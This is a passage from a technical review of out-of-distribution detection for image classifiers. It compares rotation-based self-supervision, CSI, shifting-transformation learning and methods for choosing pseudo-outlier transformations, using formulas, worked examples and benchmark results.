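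A mirrored 3 looks different from a normal one, so a network trained on 3s can learn to tell them apart, and it then fails on 8s, which look much the same when mirrored. A network trained on 8s has little to learn from mirroring. The success with shifted 8s is harder to explain if the task requires knowledge of the object, because the position of the ink reveals a shift in any digit. Golan and El-Yaniv conclude only that the network must be able to tell the transformations apart on its own training class. When they changed an image of a 0 step by step to raise its score under a network trained on 3s, it came to look like a 3, so that network, at least, had learned something specific to its class.

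Golan and El-Yaniv also briefly tried the method with class labels. They gave one network two outputs, one for the CIFAR-10 class and one for the transformation, and used only the transformation output for detection. This method had an AUROC of 95.7% on shrunken Tiny ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.1% for an established detector. Tack and colleagues later found that faulty resizing had made those test images too easy to spot.

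In *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a second output layer to predict which of four rotations had been applied to an image. Their detection score uses both outputs, and rates an image as more familiar when its class probabilities are far from uniform and the correct rotations get high probabilities. The average AUROC over eight kinds of OOD data was 96.2%, compared with 91.4% for plain MSP.

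Most of that gain came from images that look very different from CIFAR-10. The AUROC rose from 87.9% to 97.4% on textures and from 91.9% to 98.9% on house numbers, but only from 87.2% to 90.9% on CIFAR-100. At the threshold that catches 95% of CIFAR-100 images, the share of ID images wrongly rejected fell only from 45.9% to 44.9%. The comparison changes both the training and the score, so it can't show which of the two helped.

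In the same paper's one-class tests on CIFAR-10, predicting four rotations gave an average AUROC of 83.3%, and predicting shifts as well raised this to 90.1%. A detector trained to separate the same single class from real web images reached 87.3%. Altered copies of the training images therefore worked better than a huge collection of real outliers, and using both gave 95.6%. On 30 ImageNet classes the gap was wider, with 85.7% for altered copies and 56.1% for real outliers, although rotation alone reached only 65.3%. The rest of the gain came from shifts, resizing and extra layers that help a network compare distant parts of an image.

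### CSI: pushing the turned copies away

Tack and colleagues' method, CSI ("contrasting shifted instances"), builds on SimCLR, a standard form of contrastive learning. It rotates every photograph to four angles and treats each rotated version as a separate photograph.

Take one picture of a horse in a batch of 64 photographs, all of horses. The four rotations make 256 images, and two random alterations of each (a crop, perhaps a mirror flip, a change of colour) make 512 views. One view of the upright horse then has a single positive, the other upright view of that horse. It has 510 negatives. Of these, 504 show other horses and six show the same horse at other angles. If z is the representation of the view and z⁺ that of its positive, the loss is

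−log { exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + A + B ] }

where A adds up exp(sim(z, z′)/τ) over the views of other horses and B does the same over the six turned views. B is what CSI adds for this horse, along with the turned views of other horses in A.

Suppose the network at first ignores orientation, so that the upright view has a similarity of 0.9 to its positive and 0.8 to each of the six turned views. With τ = 0.5, and leaving A aside, the loss is 1.78. If the similarity to the turned views falls to 0, the loss drops to 0.69. The network can only achieve this reduction by encoding the horse's orientation in its representation.

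The second part of the training is the familiar task of naming the angle by which an image was rotated. A linear layer on top of the same network gives a probability for each of the four angles, and the loss is −log of the probability of the correct one, averaged over all views. Giving each angle a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39, while giving the correct angle 95% gives a loss of 0.05. Tack and colleagues add the two losses with equal weight.

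For detection, they first define a score that works with any contrastive network:

s(x) = [ highest sim(z(x_m), z(x)) over the training images x_m ] × ‖z(x)‖

The first factor is the similarity to the nearest training image. The second is the norm, or length, of the representation vector, which tends to be larger for ID images. Tack and colleagues suggest that lengthening the vectors of training images is an easy way for the network to reduce the contrastive loss.

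CSI computes this score at all four angles, comparing the turned test image with training images turned by the same amount. It divides each score by the average norm of the training images at that angle and adds up the four results. It then adds the network's raw outputs for the four correct angles, each divided by its average over the training images. A training image therefore scores 1 on average for each angle in each part, or 8 in total.

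A new image of a horse might have a nearest similarity of 0.90 and a norm 0.95 times the average at every angle, which gives 4 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 3.42. If its rotation outputs are 0.90 times the average, they add 4 × 0.90 = 3.60, for a total of 7.02. An image of a truck with a similarity of 0.70, a relative norm of 0.60 and relative rotation outputs of 0.40 gets 1.68 + 1.60 = 3.28. With a threshold of, say, 5, the detector accepts the horse and rejects the truck. Tack and colleagues make the score more stable still by averaging it over random crops and colour changes of the test image.

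When class labels are available, CSI gives each view a joint label of class and angle, such as "horse, 90 degrees". CIFAR-10's ten classes and four angles make 40 joint labels. Training pulls together the representations of views that share a joint label and pushes the others apart, so two different upright horses move closer together while an upright horse and a sideways one move apart. CSI then doesn't need a separate loss for naming the angle, because the joint labels already include it.

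Tack and colleagues then train two linear classifiers on the finished representation, one for the ten classes and one for the 40 joint labels. The faster detector computes the MSP from the ten-class output on the upright image. The other takes four times as long because it runs on the image at all four angles. At each angle it takes the ten raw class outputs for that angle, then it averages them across angles and computes the MSP from the result.

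### How much of the gain comes from rotation?

The scores that follow date from 2020 and come from ResNet-18, a small network by today's standards, trained from scratch. They are useful for comparing parts of the method with one another, less so as a guide to what a detector can achieve now. Tack and colleagues obtained these averages in the one-class test on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Scoring | AUROC |
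|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, no rotation | Similarity × norm | 87.9% |
| Contrastive, turned copies pulled together | Similarity × norm | 76.5% |
| Contrastive, turned copies pushed apart | Similarity × norm, summed over angles | 91.6% |
| Naming rotations only | Rotation outputs | 88.6% |
| Both losses | Similarity × norm, a single view | 91.3% |
| Both losses | Full CSI score | 94.3% |

Contrastive learning without rotation and predicting rotations without contrastive learning were both good detectors, but neither alone explains the 94.3%. The best evidence that orientation itself matters is the drop to 76.5% when the network learned to treat a sideways horse and an upright one as the same. It lost information that had helped it tell horses from other objects.

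The full score uses four angles and many random crops, so part of the last gain could come from using more views of the test image. The single-view result helps to separate this effect from that of training. Rotation during training raised the AUROC from 87.9% to 91.3%, and the extra views and rotation outputs at test time added another 3.0 points. This split is approximate because Tack and colleagues average over random crops by default. The 87.9% result probably used this averaging while the 91.3% result did not, so the 3.4 points credited to training may be too low.

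With labelled data the steps are easier to separate:

| Labelled training | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-30, average over eight OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier (cross-entropy) | 85.8% | 90.1% |
| Supervised contrastive learning | 88.6% | 90.2% |
| CSI, upright view only | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| CSI, averaged over four rotations | 92.2% | 95.0% |

On CIFAR-10, CSI scored 6.4 points higher than an ordinary classifier. Contrastive learning accounted for 2.8 of those points, the rotated copies for 1.9 and averaging for 1.7. On ImageNet-30, the set of 30 ImageNet classes that Hendrycks and colleagues chose for their 2019 tests, contrastive learning by itself added almost nothing, and most of the gain came from the rotated copies.

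Part of the gain from averaging over rotations is the usual benefit of averaging several predictions. Averaging also raised classification accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 96.1%. But it would hardly work with an ordinary classifier, which is trained only on upright images, so some of the gain also comes from training on rotations. Rotated copies didn't help everywhere. When the outliers were images of house numbers, the AUROC of the network trained on labelled CIFAR-10 fell from 97.3% with supervised contrastive learning to 96.5% with CSI on a single view.

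Tack and colleagues trained SimCLR and CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, then fitted a linear classifier to each frozen representation. Accuracy on the ten classes was 90.5% with SimCLR's features and 90.2% with CSI's. So the rotated copies did not make the known classes easier to tell apart, which complicates the usual explanation. They seem to teach the network how familiar objects are normally oriented. That knowledge is of little use for telling a horse from a deer, but it may be missing or wrong for an object the network has never seen.

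### What does the network look at?

A network can identify a rotation by using what it knows about objects, but the loss doesn't favor this over other methods. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, a theoretical paper from 2026, describes such tasks as encouraging a network to keep whatever semantic and geometric cues identify the transformation. These cues can include a logo in the corner, the sky, the direction of the light and a black bar at the edge of a video frame.

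Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, showed that a cue of this kind can badly damage the learned features. They drew a small arrow in one corner of every CIFAR-10 image before rotating it, so the network could work out the angle from the arrow and had almost no need to learn about the objects. When the network was trained without arrows, a classifier using its frozen features recognised 81.8% of clean images. Training with arrows reduced this to 17.8%, where guessing gives 10%. Faint colour fringes, like those a cheap lens produces, reduced it to 19.3%.

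To find the cues in ordinary photographs, Minderer and colleagues trained a second network, called a lens, to make small changes to an image that would confuse the rotation network. The rotation network was presumably using whatever the lens changed. On ImageNet, the lens altered the eyes and noses of animals first, and their legs when it was less constrained. It also covered text and watermarks. Training the rotation network on these altered images as well as the originals raised the accuracy of a classifier on its frozen features from 46.6% to 48.6%, so shortcuts seem to have been a modest problem on ImageNet. On frames from YouTube videos, the lens mostly changed overlaid text and strong horizontal and vertical edges, which Minderer and colleagues tentatively attribute to black bars.

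The attention maps of Gidaris and colleagues are consistent with the ImageNet result. Their rotation network focused on eyes, noses, tails and heads, roughly the same regions as a network trained to recognise objects. Yamaguchi, Kanai and colleagues (2019) report in *Image Enhanced Rotation Prediction for Self-Supervised Learning* that rotation prediction captures the shape of objects but hardly any of their texture. A detector that relies on this task may therefore miss a new class that has a familiar shape and differs only in texture.

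The most useful test for OOD detection comes from *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, in which Wallace and Hariharan (2020) trained rotation networks on 16 datasets, from road signs to skin lesions. They taught each network to name rotations using only half of a dataset's classes, then tested it on all of them. Networks trained on a full dataset had learned little about its classes when the ability to name rotations carried over well to unseen classes, and more when it carried over badly.

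Birds and aircraft were among the datasets where the network learned little. You can tell that a bird is upside down without knowing its species. When Wallace and Hariharan looked up the images that the network represented as most similar to a given bird, they found birds of quite different colours in the same pose. This is a weakness for representation learning and a more serious one for detection, because a network that can predict the rotation of any bird will not flag a new species as unfamiliar. The rotation score should be most useful when new classes differ from the known ones in their parts and posture, and least useful for the fine distinctions of near-OOD detection.

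On microscope images of colon tissue, the network predicted the rotation correctly 95% of the time, even though tissue has no natural top or bottom. Yet its features gave less than 60% accuracy when used to classify the tissue, compared with 79% for features from a random, untrained network. Wallace and Hariharan conclude that the network had found a hidden cue, which they did not identify. High accuracy on the rotation task therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned about objects.

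None of these experiments isolates the position of the sky or the direction of the light. *Self-supervised Domain Adaptation for Computer Vision Tasks* (2019) warns that rotation prediction on whole images may have a trivial solution, and avoids it by rotating cropped regions. The rotation networks that Tack and colleagues trained on ImageNet-30 without labels, for comparison with CSI, provide some indirect evidence. Their AUROC was 89.9% on textures, which often look alike at every angle, and 52.6% on photographs of places, where the top and bottom are obvious even to a network not trained on rooms or landscapes. This pattern would appear if the networks predicted the angle from floors, ceilings and skies, although other explanations are possible. CSI reached 78.3% on the same photographs of places, its lowest score on any of the eight datasets.

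A network can also misjudge the rotation of a familiar object. *Learning to Stop Overthinking at Test Time* (2025) reports a heavily noisy image of an upright cat for which the network grew steadily more confident of the class "cat" while predicting a rotation of 270 degrees. The network did not have this problem with a ship that had many clear edges. A score that adds rotation confidence to class confidence would rate the cat lower because of the noise.

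Upright posture is still a strong cue for recent systems. *ContextShift* (2026) tested object detectors, networks that locate and label the objects in a scene, on scenes in which objects had been moved, resized or rotated. Rotation did the most harm, reducing the number of predictions per image by 30.2%, compared with 9.3% for a change of position. The networks mostly missed the rotated objects rather than mislabelling them. This supports the idea that networks learn what objects look like when upright, even without being trained to predict rotation angles.

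### Later tests

CSI's advantage shrank when other researchers ran the comparison. For OpenOOD v1.5 in 2023, Zhang and colleagues trained many detectors under one protocol, using the same kind of small network for CIFAR as Tack and colleagues. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 88.0% for plain MSP, 89.5% for CSI, 92.7% for the simpler rotation method of Hendrycks and colleagues, and 94.8% for outlier exposure with real images. The protocol may not have suited CSI, because its network classified only 91.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly in this test, compared with 94.8% in the original paper.

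The simpler method did less well with more classes. For CIFAR-100, predicting rotations lowered the near-OOD AUROC from 80.3% to 76.4%. On the full ImageNet, it made little difference to near-OOD AUROC (76.5% against 76.0%) but raised far-OOD AUROC from 85.2% to 90.0%. The far-OOD gain matches the 2019 results, where the largest gains were on textures and house numbers. With 100 or 1,000 classes, many of the new objects presumably share parts and posture with some known class, so the network can predict their angles too.

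CSI is missing from the ImageNet results because it needed too much compute for Zhang and colleagues to run. The network processes eight views of every photograph at each step, combining four rotations with two alterations. CSI's test-time averaging also makes it hard to compare with other methods, so *Class-Specific Semantic Reconstruction for Open Set Recognition* (2022) turned the averaging off to make the comparison fair.

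CSI is now used mainly as a baseline. *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) lists it in an ImageNet comparison with an average AUROC of 86.5% and an FPR95 of 56.1% over four test sets. The task of naming the rotation is now also used to train models that answer questions about pictures. *V-GIFT* (2026) rotates photographs by a multiple of 90 degrees and trains such a model to reply with the angle. This is one of several exercises meant to make the model rely more on the image.

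## How can transformations be chosen without any real outliers?

Rotation works well on CIFAR-10 but may not work on a new dataset. An engineer could train a detector with each candidate transformation and compare the detectors on real OOD images, but often has no such images. Choosing on the final test images would inflate the reported performance, a flaw that critics have found in published work. Researchers have therefore tried to choose transformations using the training images, their class labels, artificial outliers, or unlabelled data from the place where the detector will run.

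### OOD-ness

Tack and colleagues choose shifting transformations by their OOD-ness. They first train a contrastive network on the ID images without the transformation. They then score each original image and each transformed copy by its similarity to the nearest training image, multiplied by the norm of its representation. The transformation's OOD-ness is this score's AUROC for separating the copies from the originals.

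Their rule is to choose the transformation with the highest OOD-ness, provided that the altered image still shows something meaningful. A good negative should be near the training data, but not too near. Measuring OOD-ness takes little compute because one trained network can score every candidate, whereas testing a candidate inside CSI requires a separate training run.

Tack and colleagues rated six transformations in the one-class test on CIFAR-10. Contrastive learning without any of them has an AUROC of 87.9% on this test. Cutout blanks out a rectangle, and Sobel filtering reduces a picture to its edges.

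| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC with copies pushed apart | AUROC with copies pulled together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2% | 94.3% | 76.5% |
| Patch permutation | 83.8% | 90.7% | 73.1% |
| Cutout | 79.5% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Blur | 76.0% | 89.2% | 88.0% |
| Noise | 74.4% | 89.3% | 85.5% |
| Sobel filtering | 69.2% | 88.3% | 85.0% |

The OOD-ness ranking matches the detection ranking at the top and bottom but not in the middle, where cutout is third in OOD-ness and fifth in detection, and noise is the reverse. The rank correlation is 0.77, which is weak evidence with only six transformations. The mismatch matters little here, because the four weaker transformations are all within one point of each other in detection. The two best transformations also rank highest in OOD-ness, but their OOD-ness scores didn't predict the size of rotation's lead over permutation, which is only 1.4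 points in OOD-ness but 3.6 points in detection.

The last column shows that rotation and permutation, which have the highest OOD-ness, also do the most damage when the network learns to ignore them.

The rule doesn't measure whether an image is a meaningful picture, so the engineer has to judge that. Pure static would presumably have an OOD-ness close to 100%, yet a detector trained against it did no better than guessing on CIFAR-100. Only the engineer's judgement that static isn't meaningful excludes it.

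OOD-ness also depends on which changes the contrastive network has learned to ignore. Ordinary contrastive training pulls together copies that differ in cropping, mirroring or colour, so these changes should get a low OOD-ness however much they alter a picture. Conversion to grey is one of these changes. When Tack and colleagues removed it from training, the AUROC fell from 87.9% to 78.4%, but when they used grey copies as negatives instead, it rose to 88.3%, the same result as for Sobel filtering.

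The rule also doesn't determine how many transformations to use. When Tack and colleagues combined rotation with noise, blur or permutation, the AUROC rose from 94.31% to between 94.60% and 94.66%, but they kept to rotation alone for simplicity. On their poster, they list which transformations to contrast as an open question.

### Textures, where rotation does nothing

OOD-ness is better tested on a dataset where it contradicts the usual choice of rotation. Tack and colleagues used the Describable Textures Dataset (DTD) as ID data and Textile, a collection of fabric photographs made for testing inspection systems, as OOD data. Most textures have no natural top or bottom, so rotation had an OOD-ness of 50.6% on DTD, about chance level, while Gaussian noise had 75.7%.

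| Training on DTD | AUROC against Textile |
|---|---|
| Contrastive, no shifting transformation | 70.3% |
| CSI with rotation | 65.9% |
| CSI with noise | 80.1% |

Rotation made detection worse, while noise improved it by almost ten points. Rotation probably hurts because the contrastive loss requires the network to tell the four rotated copies apart. The network can do this for a horse by encoding which way is up, but for a close-up of gravel it has to find some other difference, which is unlikely to help with cloth.

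The success of noise is more surprising, because noisy copies worked badly for outlier exposure. The difference may be the training task. In CSI, a network that detects only the noise still has a high loss, because it must also distinguish each photograph from all the others. Textures also differ in their fine grain, so a network sensitive to grain may have an advantage on this dataset. Both explanations are guesses, and the experiment covers only one pair of datasets and two transformations. Still, OOD-ness correctly predicted that the transformation that worked best on ordinary photographs would fail on textures. This is stronger evidence for OOD-ness than the CIFAR-10 ranking.

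### Shifting-transformation learning

Mohseni, Vahdat and Yadawa (2021), in *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choose a set of transformations at once and give each a weight. The seven candidates are rotation, translation, noise, blur, cutout, sharpening and colour distortion. Each has several levels. For example, rotation has four angles, and cutout removes either nothing or a rectangle of one of three sizes.

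All the tasks share one feature extractor, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. Several heads, which are small two-layer networks, take these numbers as input, and each handles one task. The main head classifies ordinary training images. Each chosen transformation adds two heads for transformed images. One predicts the level of the transformation, and the other predicts the class of the object.

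When a photograph of a horse is turned by 90 degrees, the correct answer is "90 degrees" for the level head and "horse" for the class head. The transformed images keep their labels and serve as extra tasks, although the method's name suggests outliers. The training never rewards the network for being uncertain about an image, whereas outlier exposure would train it towards an even split across the classes.

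With N chosen transformations, the total loss is

L_total = L_main + (1/N) Σ λ_n L_level,n + (1/N) Σ λ′_n L_class,n

where L_main is the ordinary classification loss, L_level,n and L_class,n are the losses of the two heads for transformation n, and λ_n and λ′_n are their weights. Without class labels, only the level heads remain.

For detection, the fuller score adds up the class probabilities from the main head and all the other class heads, using the learned weights, and measures how far the result is from an even split. Suppose there are four class heads with equal weights, and each gives 80% to one class and divides the rest evenly. For a horse, all four give 80% to "horse", so the combined probability is also 80%. For an apple, two might favor "bird", one "frog" and one "ship", which leaves "bird" with 41%. The combined score is therefore lower for the apple, even though each head is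 as confident about the apple as about the horse. A faster score uses the main head alone.

### Choosing the set and the weights

Seven transformations can form 128 different sets, too many to train in full, so Mohseni and colleagues search them with Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to decide what to try next. For each set it proposes, they train a network for 50 epochs with all weights at 1 and measure the main head's classification loss on held-out ID images. They choose the set with the lowest loss, without using any OOD images, real or artificial.

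They then tune the weights of the chosen set by gradient descent. Let θ stand for the network's parameters and α for the size of a training step. One step on the training images gives

θ′ = θ − α ∇L_total(θ)

The new parameters depend on the weights, so one can ask how the held-out loss at θ′ would change if a weight were slightly larger. Write g_n for the gradient of task n's loss at θ, and v for the gradient of the held-out classification loss at θ′. By the chain rule, the answer is

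∂L_held-out / ∂λ_n = −(α/N) g_n · v

If g_n and v point in similar directions, this is negative, so raising the weight lowers the held-out loss. A task therefore gains weight when training on it also improves classification of images the network hasn't trained on, and loses weight when it makes that classification worse. Mohseni and colleagues alternate between one training step and one adjustment of the task weights.

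The sets differ from one dataset to the next. The table gives the chosen transformations with their weights, and the AUROC averaged over six OOD datasets:

| ID data | Chosen set | Ordinary classifier | Main head alone | All class heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Colour 3.28, rotation 2.75, sharpening 2.69 | 88.98% | 93.83% | 95.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | Blur 4.31, sharpening 3.96, translation 2.96, colour 2.26 | 76.84% | 79.30% | 84.35% |
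| ImageNet-30 | Noise 5.38, sharpening 4.76, rotation 3.38 | 87.01% | 92.59% | 96.69% |

CSI with averaging over rotations reached 94.37%, 79.98% and 95.67% in the same comparison. The new method therefore scored higher on all three datasets, but by a wide margin only on CIFAR-100.

The main-head column helps separate the effect of better training from the effect of combining several predictions. On CIFAR-10, training accounts for 4.85 points of the gain and the extra heads for 1.84. On CIFAR-100, the extra heads contribute more, adding 5.05 points compared with 2.46 from training.

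Ordinary augmentation can produce much of the training gain. Mohseni and colleagues trained plain classifiers with AutoAugment and RandAugment, two standard recipes that alter training images at random and keep the labels. The better of the two reached 92.72% on CIFAR-10 and 78.68% on CIFAR-100, about a point or less below the main head. When they used their own transformations as augmentation, the images were so strongly distorted that training failed to converge. Giving each transformation its own head avoids this problem.

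The results behind the CIFAR-100 average also vary widely between test sets. Adding the class heads to the level heads raised the AUROC from 77.87% to 92.62% on the scene photographs of Places365 and from 79.25% to 91.56% on CIFAR-10, but lowered it from 85.47% to 77.99% on textures. On LSUN, another collection of scene photographs, the final figure was 74.01%, hardly better than the ordinary classifier's 73.73%. Mohseni and colleagues don't explain why the results on two collections of scenes differ so much. The CIFAR-10 result is odd too, since outlier exposure with real images reached only 76.70% on the same pair of datasets in tests by Wan and colleagues. I would want an independent check before relying on either of the figures above 90%.

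The method also requires a lot of computation. Each training step processes every level of every chosen transformation, and the final networks train for 800 epochs. Scoring a test set took 76.3 seconds, compared with 9.3 for an ordinary classifier and 163.2 for CSI with averaging.

### Where rotation fails on photographs

Mohseni and colleagues showed that the best choice depends on the data by training networks with each transformation alone and each pair, using only the heads that predict the transformation level. Rotation was the most effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-30, but among the least effective on CIFAR-100, where sharpening and colour distortion did best.

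This finding comes from only one OOD dataset, CIFAR-10, but other results support it. In the main comparison on the same dataset pair, the rotation method of Hendrycks and colleagues reached 74.73% and single-view CSI 75.98%, both below the ordinary classifier's 78.26%. In the OpenOOD benchmark, predicting rotations also lowered near-OOD performance on CIFAR-100.

Unlike textures, most CIFAR-100 photographs show objects with a clear top and bottom, so their rotated copies should be easy to distinguish from the originals. When Tack and colleagues trained on one broad group of CIFAR-100 classes at a time, CSI with rotation reached 89.6%, compared with 79.8% for the next best method. The trouble seems to arise when a network learns all 100 classes together and can then also tell which way up most new objects should be. OOD-ness can't detect this problem because it measures only how much rotation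 changes the familiar images.

### Why should classification loss predict detection?

Mohseni and colleagues checked their selection method with CIFAR-10 as ID data and CIFAR-100 as OOD data:

| Selection | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All seven transformations, equal weights | 90.36% |
| All seven, tuned weights | 91.72% |
| Chosen set, equal weights | 92.90% |
| Chosen set, tuned weights | 93.12% |
| Set and weights chosen with real outliers | 93.24% |

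The full pool of transformations did almost three points worse than the chosen set with tuned weights. Most of the gain came from choosing the set. Mohseni and colleagues suspect that tuning the weights helps less because each adjustment is based only on the next step, whereas the search evaluates a set over a whole training run.

For the last row, they used web photographs from 80 Million Tiny Images to choose settings, preferring those that made the network's probabilities for these photographs more even. Using these real outliers improved the result by 0.12 points. Repeated runs of the full method on CIFAR-10 varied by about as much, so the gain may be due to chance.

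It isn't obvious why this should work, since the classification loss on ID images contains no term for new classes. A plausible explanation is the effect on the classifier's confidence. The loss is high when the network is confidently wrong about a held-out image, so choosing for a low loss favours networks whose confidence depends on features that really identify a class. Such a network should have low confidence on an apple, which lacks most of the features of a bird or a truck. This could matter a good deal in near-OOD detection, where most of the performance comes from uncertainty between known classes.

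In CSI, however, rotated negatives greatly improved detection without making the known classes any easier to tell apart. An engineer who judged transformations by whether they improved classification would have found no reason to use rotation.

When Hendrycks and colleagues applied outlier exposure to an already trained CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved greatly, but classification error rose slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%. When they used it from the start of training, the error fell to 4.26% and detection was even better. The first case is more worrying for the selection rule, because the classification loss could easily fail to reflect, or even penalise, a very large gain in detection.

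The rule therefore makes most sense for shifting-transformation learning, the method it was designed for. There, the transformed images provide extra training on the known classes, and the main head benefits through the shared features. The rule is a much poorer guide for images that the network must learn to reject, because those are meant to teach it about everything outside the known classes.

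In shifting-transformation learning, the search chose sharpening and colour distortion, although both did comparatively badly on CIFAR-10 when networks were trained with one or two transformations. They may work better alongside other transformations, or with the class heads added. The search may also have chosen them because they help classification, while rotation contributes most to detection. The published comparison can't separate these explanations.

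### Altered images as a validation set

Classification loss does not help in choosing the weight λ in outlier exposure, for the reason just given. Hendrycks and colleagues chose λ using their validation set of jigsaws, blends and other altered ID images. Some blends took the arithmetic mean of two photographs' pixel values, and others took the geometric mean. For pixel values of 0.9 and 0.1, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is 0.3, so a geometric blend is dark wherever either photograph is dark.

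They used the same weight for every image task, and also required that it have a negligible effect on classification accuracy.

The alternative, tuning on a sample of each OOD test set, can overstate how well a detector works. Mohseni and colleagues tested two older detectors, ODIN and Mahalanobis, which engineers have usually tuned this way. On six OOD datasets tested one at a time, ODIN averaged 91.15% and Mahalanobis 95.35%. On an equal mixture of the same six datasets, they scored 88.10% and 92.24%. Outlier exposure, with its fixed λ, did slightly better on the mixture (96.88%) than on average over the separate datasets (96.24%). Deployment is closer to the mixture, because engineers can't know in advance which kinds of unfamiliar images a system will receive.

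An engineer could also use altered images to choose the training transformation. One might train against jigsaws and validate on inverted, speckled and blended images, which would expose a network that had learned only to find patch seams. But passing such a test doesn't prove that the network will recognise new classes. The detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues trained on randomly changed pixels would have passed validation on uniform noise, which it detected perfectly, yet it did worse than guessing on CIFAR-100. Blends are a harder test because they contain no obvious grain, though a network could still pass by detecting faint double outlines.

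The more choices depend on a validation set, the more harm a poor one can do. The damage is limited when the set is used only to tune one weight in a method that already uses real outliers. But using it to choose which pseudo-outliers the network trains on can favour whichever transformation best teaches the network to spot other transformations, rather than real outliers.

### Tuning on unlabelled data

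A factory that wants to find defective goods may have a better source of information in a batch of recent, unsorted photographs, some of which show defects. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2025) presents ST-SSAD, a method that uses such a batch to adjust the transformation itself. The batch must contain real outliers, but nobody has to identify them.

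The detector trains on photographs of normal items and on altered copies that stand in for defects. If the copies resemble the real defects, then normal images and copies together should look like the unsorted batch, which also contains normal and defective items. Yoo and colleagues measure the agreement with the loss

L_val = average over the batch of ½ ( ‖z − μ_normal‖ + ‖z − μ_altered‖ )

where z is the network's representation of an image in the batch, and μ_normal and μ_altered are the average representations of the normal training images and the altered copies. Before computing it, they rescale all the representations so that their total spread is fixed. Otherwise the network could reduce the loss just by shrinking every distance.

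As a one-dimensional example, suppose normal images lie at 0 and real defects at 4, with one of each in the batch. The loss is 1.21 if the altered copies lie at 2, falls to 1.00 if they lie at 4, and rises to 1.15 if they overshoot to 6. If the copies start at 2, following the slope of the loss downwards moves them to 4, where the real defects are. But it moves copies that start at 1 back to 0, where they are identical to normal images and the loss is 1.15.

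Yoo and colleagues run the method from four different starting points and keep the run whose anomaly scores vary most across the batch, since a wide spread suggests that the detector has separated two groups.

In each run, they alternate between training the detector and adjusting the alteration, as Mohseni and colleagues do with the network and the weights. This requires an alteration whose effect changes smoothly with its settings. Ordinary cutout has hard edges, so they replace it with a soft dark patch of adjustable size, shape and angle. For anomalies that affect the whole image, they use rotation by an adjustable angle.

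The first tests used artificial defects made with the soft patch itself, in 25 combinations of size and shape. The method recovered approximately the right settings and detected the defects perfectly, as expected when the same process produces both the alterations and the defects. The harder tests were 18 tasks with house-number digits and 23 with real industrial defects. In each digit task, the normal digit was 2 or 6 and the anomaly was one other digit. Tuned rotation averaged an AUROC of 80.6% on these tasks, compared with 71.4% for angles drawn at random in every epoch, and was the best method in 16 of the 18.

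The results on industrial defects were less convincing. The tuned patch averaged 72.2% and random patches 68.4%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Some failures clearly occurred because tuning can find good settings for an alteration but can't make up for the wrong alteration. For example, oil stains on tiles are brighter than their surroundings, but the patch can only darken an image, and tuning reached 55.4% where random patches reached 83.7%. On carpets with metal contamination, the tuned detector had an AUROC of 7.6%, so it nearly always rated the contaminated carpets as more normal than the clean ones.

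Another drawback affects detectors that must handle unexpected anomalies. Each of the 41 tasks had only one kind of anomaly, and the batch used for tuning contained that same kind. A detector tuned to bent wires in last month's photographs may be no better at noticing a missing cable next month. This hardly matters when the fault is known and recurring, but for an image classifier that accepts any picture a user uploads, it brings back the bias towards collected outliers that pseudo-outliers were meant to avoid.

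In *TSA on AutoPilot*, Deforce, Lee and colleagues extend self-tuning to time series such as sensor readings. Their method selects the type of alteration as well as its settings, which addresses the weakness that the oil stains exposed. They demonstrate the selection in case studies, where the candidates imitate spikes, sudden breaks and changes of trend. These are easier to list in advance than the ways a photograph can be unfamiliar.

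Recent work has also returned to choosing without any labels. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, studied ten detectors for graphs, which are data made up of items and the links between them. Detection depended substantially on the training task, its settings and the weights used to combine several tasks. Mohseni and colleagues faced the same decisions with images. Li and colleagues propose making them with an internal evaluation that uses no anomaly labels, and report that it works across a range of benchmark datasets. Graphs have no natural upright orientation, as many photographs do, so the method would need separate tests on photographs.

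## Do images with their objects broken up or removed make good outliers?

Networks trained against noisy copies learned only to detect the noise. An outlier that keeps the colours, textures and background of a training photograph but loses its object should avoid this problem, because the network would have to look at the object to tell the copy from the original. Engineers have made such outliers by shuffling pieces of the photograph, erasing the object and filling the hole, and using the background alone.

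### Why keep the background?

Classifiers often treat a familiar background as evidence of a familiar object. Kim, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Key Feature Replacement of In-Distribution Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on CIFAR-100 photographs. Its average confidence was about 60% for "ship" on pictures of the sea and about 40% for "airplane" on pictures of mountains.

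*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) sets out the calculation behind the remedy, following an idea of Ren and colleagues. Split an image x into its background x_B and its semantic content x_S, and suppose that the two are independent. As before, p is the density of ID images and q the density of altered copies. If the alteration preserves the background, then p(x_B) ≈ q(x_B), and

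p(x) / q(x) = [ p(x_S) p(x_B) ] / [ q(x_S) q(x_B) ] ≈ p(x_S) / q(x_S)

The left-hand side is the ratio that outlier exposure teaches an ideal network, so the background drops out of the detector's decision.

The object and the background are probably not independent, since ships, for example, are mostly at sea. It is also hard to keep q(x_B) matched to p(x_B). If the alteration leaves a line or a smear, the two no longer match, and the network can use that mark to tell altered images from originals.

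### Negative data augmentation

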